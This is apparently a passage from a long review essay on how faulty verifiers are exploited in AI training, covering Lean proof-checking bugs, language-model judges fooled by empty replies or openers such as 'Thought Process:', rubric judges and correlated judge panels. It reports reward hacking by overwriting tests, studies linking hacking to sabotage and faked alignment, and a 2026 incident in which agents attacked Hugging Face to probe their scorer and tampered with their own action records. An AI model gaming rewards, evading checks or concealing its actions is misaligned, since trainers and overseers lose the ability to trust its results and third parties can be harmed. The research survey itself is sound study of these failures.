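In 2025 some proofs passed for a different reason, a fault in the software around the kernel. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) presents two language models, with 7 and 671 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Training used GRPO, with Lean as the verifier. On PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, the smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that it often used functions for the sizes of sets, such as `Cardinal.toNat`,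 and described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

Within a day or two, Lean users noticed that both example proofs in the paper skipped the hard part. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used:

1. `Cardinal.toNat` introduced a technical detail that Lean could not resolve, which should have caused an error message.
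2. The proof then called `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful next step. When the search fails, the command fills the gap with a placeholder called `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning.
3. Lean suppressed the error message because it treated the placeholder as a sign that an earlier error had already been reported.
4. The error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further, so the theorem never reached the kernel and the warning about the placeholder never appeared.

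The proof looked complete because Lean showed no errors or warnings. Zhu reduced the fault to a few lines that appeared to prove "False", which should never have a proof. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, replied that this was a "user interface bug", not a fault in the kernel. Lean had not added the false theorem to its list of known results, so no later proof could use it.

DeepSeek's own checking was also at fault. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion Jiang started in 2025, an author of the previous version said that its checker relied on warning messages and that the new one probably did too. Rute (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that rerunning the kernel on the finished theorems would not have exposed the fault, because there was no finished theorem to check. Checking in Lean which axioms the theorem depended on would have exposed it, because Lean would have reported that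 the theorem didn't exist. A program for grading students' homework also caught the fault.

Rute lists only three affected proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F. The miniF2F proof was one of 439 that DeepSeek released, and it came from the validation half of the benchmark, so it did not affect the reported test score of 88.9%. Zhu suspected that all the smaller model's proofs that used `Cardinal.toNat` had the same fault.

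Training may have reinforced the exploit, since the smaller model used the unusual functions often and the previous version's author had never seen `apply?` in its proofs. But nobody in these discussions compared the model before and after training. The smaller model passed only 23 of 658 problems on PutnamBench, though it could have passed almost any of them if it had fully learned the trick.

This was an error in the verifier rather than a badly written statement, so better checking removes it. The exploited form stopped working in Lean 4.13.0, and the developers fixed a related one in 4.20.0. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later checked the axioms behind every successful proof from three provers and found no hidden placeholders in the proofs from two of them, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model.

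The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", and the developers released a fix an hour after his report. Lean's developers (2026) also encourage others to write independent kernels, because a disagreement between two kernels reveals an error in at least one. A second kernel helps only if it doesn't share the error, as with a second finite element program, and neither kernel checks whether the statement is the right one to prove.

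### Checking the statement as well as the proof

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested this limit by planting errors in formal models of games and in proofs about them. One checker was an ordinary Python program. The other combined Lean with a separate audit of the theorem statements:

| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and statement audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | 12 of 12 found | 12 of 12 found |
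| Python and Lean models that differ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Theorem that holds only because its assumptions are impossible or no starting state exists | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | none | none |
| Theorem about the wrong goal or model version | none | none |

In line with the second prediction, the stricter checker found more errors in the proofs but none in the rules of the game. A proof about the wrong rules can still be valid, so only a comparison with the real game would reveal the mistake.

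Automatic checks can still find some faults in a statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the same proof again. A real proof should now fail, and if it still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this check after a statement with two incompatible assumptions had passed a different check because its translation back into English seemed faithful to the original.

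Comparing a statement with its source requires someone, or another AI system, to read both. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a project that had linked a construction relying on five unproven assumptions to a target theorem that had none. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had access to both the English and Lean versions of each PutnamBench problem. While working on the proofs, it found 15 statements that didn't match and proposed corrections. The company checked them by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 15.

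When the statements are right, Lean lets people trust AI proofs that they could not easily check themselves. Axiom Prover, the leading system on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, has solved 264 of them. *MechGeo* (2026) proved 12 of 14 olympiad geometry statements, while the next best system listed had proved two. For the remaining two statements, MechGeo produced counterexamples that the kernel verified, which showed that assumptions were missing. After experts added the missing assumptions, MechGeo proved both statements.

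*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean proof of part of a conjecture that certain curved spaces must be highly symmetric. The proof at first assumed several results from earlier papers, so an error in any of them could have made the proof worthless. The mathematicians had an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to exploit these assumptions, either by proving the next case, which they believed was out of reach, or by finding a counterexample to one of the earlier results. The agent failed to prove the next case but found two faulty assumptions. One accurately translated a claim that was itself wrong, and the other did not match its source.

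The mathematicians then replaced the assumptions one by one with Lean proofs and read the final statements themselves. The formal proof differs from the written one in places, so it confirms the main result but not every intermediate claim in the paper.

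## Language-model judges that are repaired and fooled again

Lean can check a proof because every step is formal. Most answers are not written formally, and a program that compares text may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Trainers therefore often use a language model as the verifier, or judge. It receives the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and is instructed to decide whether the response matches the reference. Its "yes" or "no" becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

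The verdict usually depends on the scores that the model gives "yes" and "no" as its next word. Anything in the response can shift those scores, including words that are irrelevant to whether the answer is right. Researchers who discover such words can retrain the judge to reject them, but other words may still fool it.

### Blank responses and stock openers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained only opening phrases such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

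Zhao and colleagues then gave many judges ten responses without content, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on five sets of questions. The table compares how often the judges accepted them with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of ordinary responses:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
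| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The six judges are about equally accurate on ordinary responses but differ greatly on empty ones. This fits the first prediction, since average accuracy is a poor measure of the errors a policy can learn to exploit.

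The last judge in the table is the one Zhao and colleagues repaired. They cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses, so the judge learned to reject more than the specific responses it was trained on. But they tested it only on fixed responses, not on the outputs of a policy being trained against it.

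Asking the same judge several times was less reliable. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't separate their effects, but the results are consistent with the third prediction, that repeating a flawed judgement is a poor defence.

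### A retrained judge in the training loop

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested whether a repair holds up during training. They first collected short strings that a language model might plausibly write and that made judges accept a response. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string worked on more than 90% of the problems. Qwen3-30B accepted "Okay," as a complete response to 85% of the problems in the mathematics dataset MATH. These figures describe the worst case, in which the string replaces the whole response. Adding a string to an ordinary wrong answer worked less often, on 58% of problems for the most vulnerable judge and at most 23% for judges based on Qwen or Gemma models.

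They then retrained Qwen3-30B to reject the strings and used both versions to train a small policy with half a billion parameters. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 outputs. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them:

| Dataset and measure | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MATH, wrongly accepted outputs (median) | 168 | 40 |
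| GSM8K, collapsed runs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K, wrongly accepted outputs (median) | 86 | 17 |

With the original judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were completely empty. The policy had found this exploit on its own, and empty outputs were not among the types of string used to retrain the judge. Retraining still cut the number of empty outputs accepted from 11,594 to 74 across all runs. As with Zhao and colleagues' judge, the repair therefore worked against more than the known exploits.

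The retraining did not block every attack. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two other models and found 3,954 new strings. For each of four retrained judges, they measured the share of problems on which at least one new string fooled the judge. This share ranged from 8.75% to 31%, and was 10.25% for Qwen3-30B. These figures don't show how often a typical string works. A result of 10.25% could mean that every string works on the same tenth of the problems, or that the average string works on only about one problem in 39,000.

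The policies trained against the retrained Qwen3-30B did not collapse, so they apparently didn't learn to exploit its remaining weaknesses in 500 steps. Li and colleagues also searched the outputs of two retrained judges for strings that would fool those same judges, and found none. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might still find some.

A judge that resists the collected strings can still fail in training. The strings almost never fooled General-Verifier, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the judge made up an answer in its own reasoning and accepted the response. Zhao and colleagues had already found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space as a response on 66.8% of MATH problems, so its good result on the collected strings may partly reflect how Li and colleagues ran the test.

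Retraining a judge on more known exploits doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool. Before retraining, at least one of a separate set of strings fooled Omni-Judge, a Llama-based judge, on 30% of problems. Retraining it on ten strings of nine types lowered this to 4%. Retraining it on 50 strings, 41 of them from two types, raised it to 99.9%. The variety of strings seems to matter more than the number, but each retraining was run only once, and a Qwen-based judge showed no such effect.

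### Is there a filter for text?

Retraining a judge removes the known exploits and some similar ones, but it doesn't prevent other strings from fooling it. Structural engineers had a similar problem with projection, which removed grey areas from their designs but let one-node hinges return.

Sigmund's filter, by contrast, suppressed all fine detail, including patterns that nobody had seen yet. A similar filter for text would have to remove something that every exploit depends on but correct answers don't.

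Cleaning up the text comes closest in form. When Li and colleagues excluded strings with special symbols, formatting markers or words such as "answer", the share of problems on which a string fooled Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fooled that judge too. Stripping special markers and extra spaces from the responses didn't help Qwen3-30B. Li and colleagues did not test requiring a specific answer format, which would at least rule out empty responses.

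Zhao and colleagues had more success when they hid the question from the judge. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference answer, its average acceptance rate for empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps a judge that can't see the question is less likely to fill in the missing answer itself, as General-Verifier did. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to assess such answers.

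Rewording responses before scoring them would follow the third prediction more directly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained against a model that scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Much of the gain therefore depended on wording, though the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model scored only rephrased responses during training.

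*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. In tasks that only ask for information, the agent's final message is the only action that counts. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. One message contained nested instructions for counting calendar events but no answer, and the judge accepted it. A check on style worked against this exploit.

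Froger and colleagues added the same check of the message's style to every task, and the exploit did not return in later experiments. The new check also relied on a language model, but it could still work because it tested a different property, just as measuring rotation exposed hinges that the same solver's stress values had missed. The check rejects only one kind of message, though, so a wrong answer in plain English would pass.

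In a set of 450 hand-labelled records, 99% of the runs that Gaia2's verifier accepted were successful. The records came from various models working on the benchmark, apparently without training against the verifier, so they probably did not contain the exploit. Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on deliberately altered reference actions, but they note that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated.

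Some defences in Gupta and Joshi's survey rule out a whole class of exploits for a particular task, as renaming the trains did for logic puzzles, but none works like a filter for text in general.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Many questions in medicine or science have no single reference answer. Trainers can then give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. If criterion *k* has a weight of $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds it satisfied and 0 otherwise, the reward is

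$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose one criterion, with weight 3, requires a drug's name and dose, and another, with weight 1, requires advice to see a doctor. A response that names the drug and gives the advice but omits the dose should score 0.25. A lenient judge that gives credit for the name alone would score it 1.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies scored the same responses with the same rubrics but did not affect training. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rose together.

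At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Field | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The true shares may be higher, because a mistake counted only if the whole panel disagreed with the judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

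The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. In 36% of all cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, as with the missing dose. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

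Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They let the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked.

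Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it receives. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the responses of the policy trained with the strong judge to those of the original model. Without the rubrics, according to Gupta and Joshi, the judges preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of the prompts. The new responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of certain content, which favoured long responses with many claims, though their evidence is only a correlation.

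The weak judge's mistakes are verifier errors, while the rubrics' omissions are specification errors. A better judge reduced the verifier errors but left the specification errors in place, in line with the second prediction. Correcting the omissions would require new criteria, such as a penalty for false or irrelevant claims.

### Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

Trainers might hope that several judges from different companies would correct one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

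$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18 .$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. If adding judges leaves that correlation at 0.391, the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many are added.

If the judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these errors may be debatable, since Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many questions. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was also worth only about two independent votes.

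Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a method that estimates which influences the judges share, such as a preference for long responses, and separates them from quality. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi add that it neutralized two of the stock responses that fool judges, but that nobody has tested either approach in training.

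A majority vote is especially weak against exploits that work on several judges. On MATH, Llama-3-70B accepted "Thought process:" as a complete response to 88.7% of the problems, Qwen2.5-72B to 87.8% and GPT-4o to 22.3%. The first two must therefore both have accepted it on at least 76.5% of the problems, so a majority vote of the three would have accepted it at least that often. Requiring all three to accept would have limited the rate to at most 22.3%, but it would also have rejected every correct answer that any one of them wrongly rejected.

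## Policies that can reach their own evaluator

A policy fools a judge through the text of its response, but a language-model agent that can edit files and run commands may also be able to change the program that scores it. Some of the GPU kernels described earlier did this by replacing the function that measured their running time.

A structural optimizer cannot change its evaluator. The computed score is a function $S(x,m)$ of the output *x* and the evaluator's state *m*. Sigmund's program chooses the densities *x*, while *m* stays fixed. An agent with write access to its evaluator chooses both, and if it makes the evaluator accept everything, any *x* gets the maximum score.

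An agent may also have read about its evaluator and can plan for checks it has never encountered, whereas a density field contains no information about the solver.

Finally, each structural optimization starts from scratch, while a policy carries what it has learned to the next problem. Rewriting the test carries over especially well because the same edit works on every problem, like the shared wrong answer in the multiplication experiment.

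### Hacked examples in the training data

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring it exactly. The policy has to combine a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and a second file with the test. It returns edited versions of both and earns the reward if the returned test passes. A separate program checks the answer against the original problem but is not used in training.

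In one problem, the model must combine the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, for example with 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model failed to find a correct answer and rewrote the test to accept anything. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then repeated the training on those six, but added a common preparatory step by first training them to imitate solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. That model had occasionally tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test returned with it, a common filter that could not remove the hacked solutions. These made up 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or about 190.

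That was enough to change two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both started reinforcement learning with almost no hacking, then hacked on 80 to 90% of problems at their peak, while their true performance fell. The other four hacked little or not at all. The examples also influenced how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the test, whereas a model that had learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone changed the problem.

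The share of hacked examples seems to matter more than their number. When Khalifa and colleagues prepared Llama-3.2-3B with the original examples, its hacking rate stayed below 20%. The rate reached about 80% when they used only 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were hacked.

The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code, so they had learned something more general than one particular edit. These rates are approximate because a language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

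Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B:

- Instructions not to tamper with the test reduced hacking, but the stricter version also drove true performance to zero.
- Inoculation prompting describes the loophole during training and tells the policy that using it will work. The policy hacked almost every time in training and almost never once the researchers removed the description, but its true performance recovered only partly.
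- Penalties for hacking reduced it and let true performance keep improving.
- Removing the hacked examples before training kept hacking near zero and gave the best true performance, about 78%.

The penalties worked even though a hack still earned something. If the penalty is *p*, a hack that always passes earns 1 − *p*. Honest attempts that succeed with probability *q* earn *q* on average, so they pay better when

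$$q>1-p .$$

With a penalty of 0.75, honesty earns more reward than cheating once a quarter of honest attempts succeed, but with a penalty of 0.25, three quarters have to succeed. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested another remedy in the same environment by adding a second reward, learned from demonstrations, for outputs that resemble them. The policy rarely hacked and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. According to the paper, this depends on the demonstrations showing mostly desirable behaviour.

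### Failed attempts, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied how hacking develops without demonstrations. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the test function, but their instructions did not suggest it.

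Training went through three phases, in all five runs of each model:

1. For about ten steps, many outputs rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that always passed. This soon dominated training.

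A falling rate of attempted hacks therefore did not show that the problem had gone away. At a success rate of 15%, honest attempts earn at most 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95 points on average, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5.

Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of reward for honest solutions caused the rebound. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly and never rebounded, but Llama still did. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over. The limit resembles a verifier that rejects some correct answers. The fourth prediction is that such errors mainly hold back learning, but here, where an exploit was available, they also helped hacking take over.

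To counter hacking, Wu and Tang compared the models' internal activations for 60 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other an honest approach. They used the difference to compute a "shortcut" score for any output, which was higher for a hack than for an ordinary attempt about 97% of the time. During training, they reduced the reward of outputs with above-average scores. They compared this method with suppressing the same activations while the model wrote, and with a penalty from another language model that looked for hacking.

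| Training condition | Phi: hacks | Phi: problems solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Write access, activations suppressed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Write access, penalty from another model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Write access, reward reduced by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
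| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang gave models write access to the tests when measuring hacking but not when measuring problem-solving, so hacking could not improve the problem-solving results. Withholding write access during training worked better than any other remedy they tested. Models trained this way rarely rewrote the tests, even when they later could.

### From overwritten tests to other misbehaviour

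In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that hacking could spread to behaviour unrelated to tests. They used coding environments from the company's own training. According to later papers, models that learned to hack there also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour.

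The most reliable remedy was a form of inoculation prompting that told models during training that hacking was acceptable. The models still hacked, but the hacking no longer led to wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that models associate forbidden hacking with being a bad assistant, and permission weakens that association.

Working at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned of three hacks from either their instructions or some 70,000 artificial documents. They hacked in most runs, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the models trained on documents alone, the worst was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, which misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which an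 AI trading assistant can falsely accuse a human colleague to gain influence. The model did so 65% of the time but averaged 2.4% on the other five tests. A control model that could not hack also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes the increase harder to attribute to hacking.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had not hacked. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues had measured no benefit from it. The two studies used different models and environments, and Golechha and colleagues had less misbehaviour to prevent when they described the hacks in the instructions.

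Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour score was 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about hacking are therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it.

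*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that remedies, including inoculation, can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training examples, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when it had to format its answers as Python strings. Models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved when a later prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The models in these experiments learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning. The effect weakened but did not disappear when models trained on their own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

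### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what they did and why. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

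Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, so honest work could earn them nothing, as with the wrong tests in Jose and Stastny's environment. Within hours, agents could produce the answers the scorer expected. But they had read a paper about the evaluation and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent much of their effort getting around this check, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

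OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents were acting on a wrong model of their evaluator. A structural optimizer could not make this mistake, because a check that isn't in the program has no effect on the score or the sensitivities. An engineer can predict which errors a topology optimizer will exploit by studying the solver, but no one could have predicted the agents' attack by studying OpenAI's scorer alone.

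In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also tampered with records of their own actions, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident doesn't show that earlier reward hacking caused it.

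Testing models before release may not reveal such tendencies. After investigating several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which the task is faulty and has no permitted solution.

### Separating the agent from its evaluator

An engineer might reply that all this results from poor permissions. If the agent can't change the evaluator, *m* is fixed again, which leaves only the problem of errors in $S(x)$. For overwritten tests, the evidence supports this reply. Wu and Tang's models hardly hacked after training without write access, and they acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their own remedy. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend keeping the test read-only. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents in which strengthening the graders cut exploits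 from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

But an evaluator can still be wrong even if the policy can't change it. Simulated creatures exploited the simulator's errors without access to its code. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker looked for wrong software repairs that would pass the tests of a widely used benchmark. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on the first attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. The leaky tests in Zhang's experiment also rewarded wrong programs, although the policies couldn't edit the tests.

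An agent without write access also keeps whatever it knows about the evaluator. If it can read the tests, it can copy the expected answers. Hiding the tests prevents that, but the agent can still guess what they contain, and in the OpenAI case even a wrong guess had serious consequences.

The separation between a policy and its evaluator can also fail. A solver treats densities only as numbers, so no arrangement of them can alter its files. But an agent's output includes commands that a computer carries out, and the barriers around the agent are software with errors of their own. Developers therefore have to keep testing the isolation, especially against agents that can work for days and share what they find.

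Separating a policy from its evaluator also doesn't undo what the policy learned earlier. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on one set of exploits got better at others they had not seen. GPT-OSS models used these unseen exploits without being asked, while Qwen models improved only when asked to hack. A policy that learned to hack in a badly separated environment, or by imitating a model that hacked, could still tend to hack in a well-separated one. Removing hacks from the examples a policy imitates addresses one source of this tendency, and removing impossible tasks would remove one incentive to hack.

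How well separation works for agents on long tasks is unknown. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers for such tasks, but no study that trained agents against those verifiers and measured how verifier errors affected the result.
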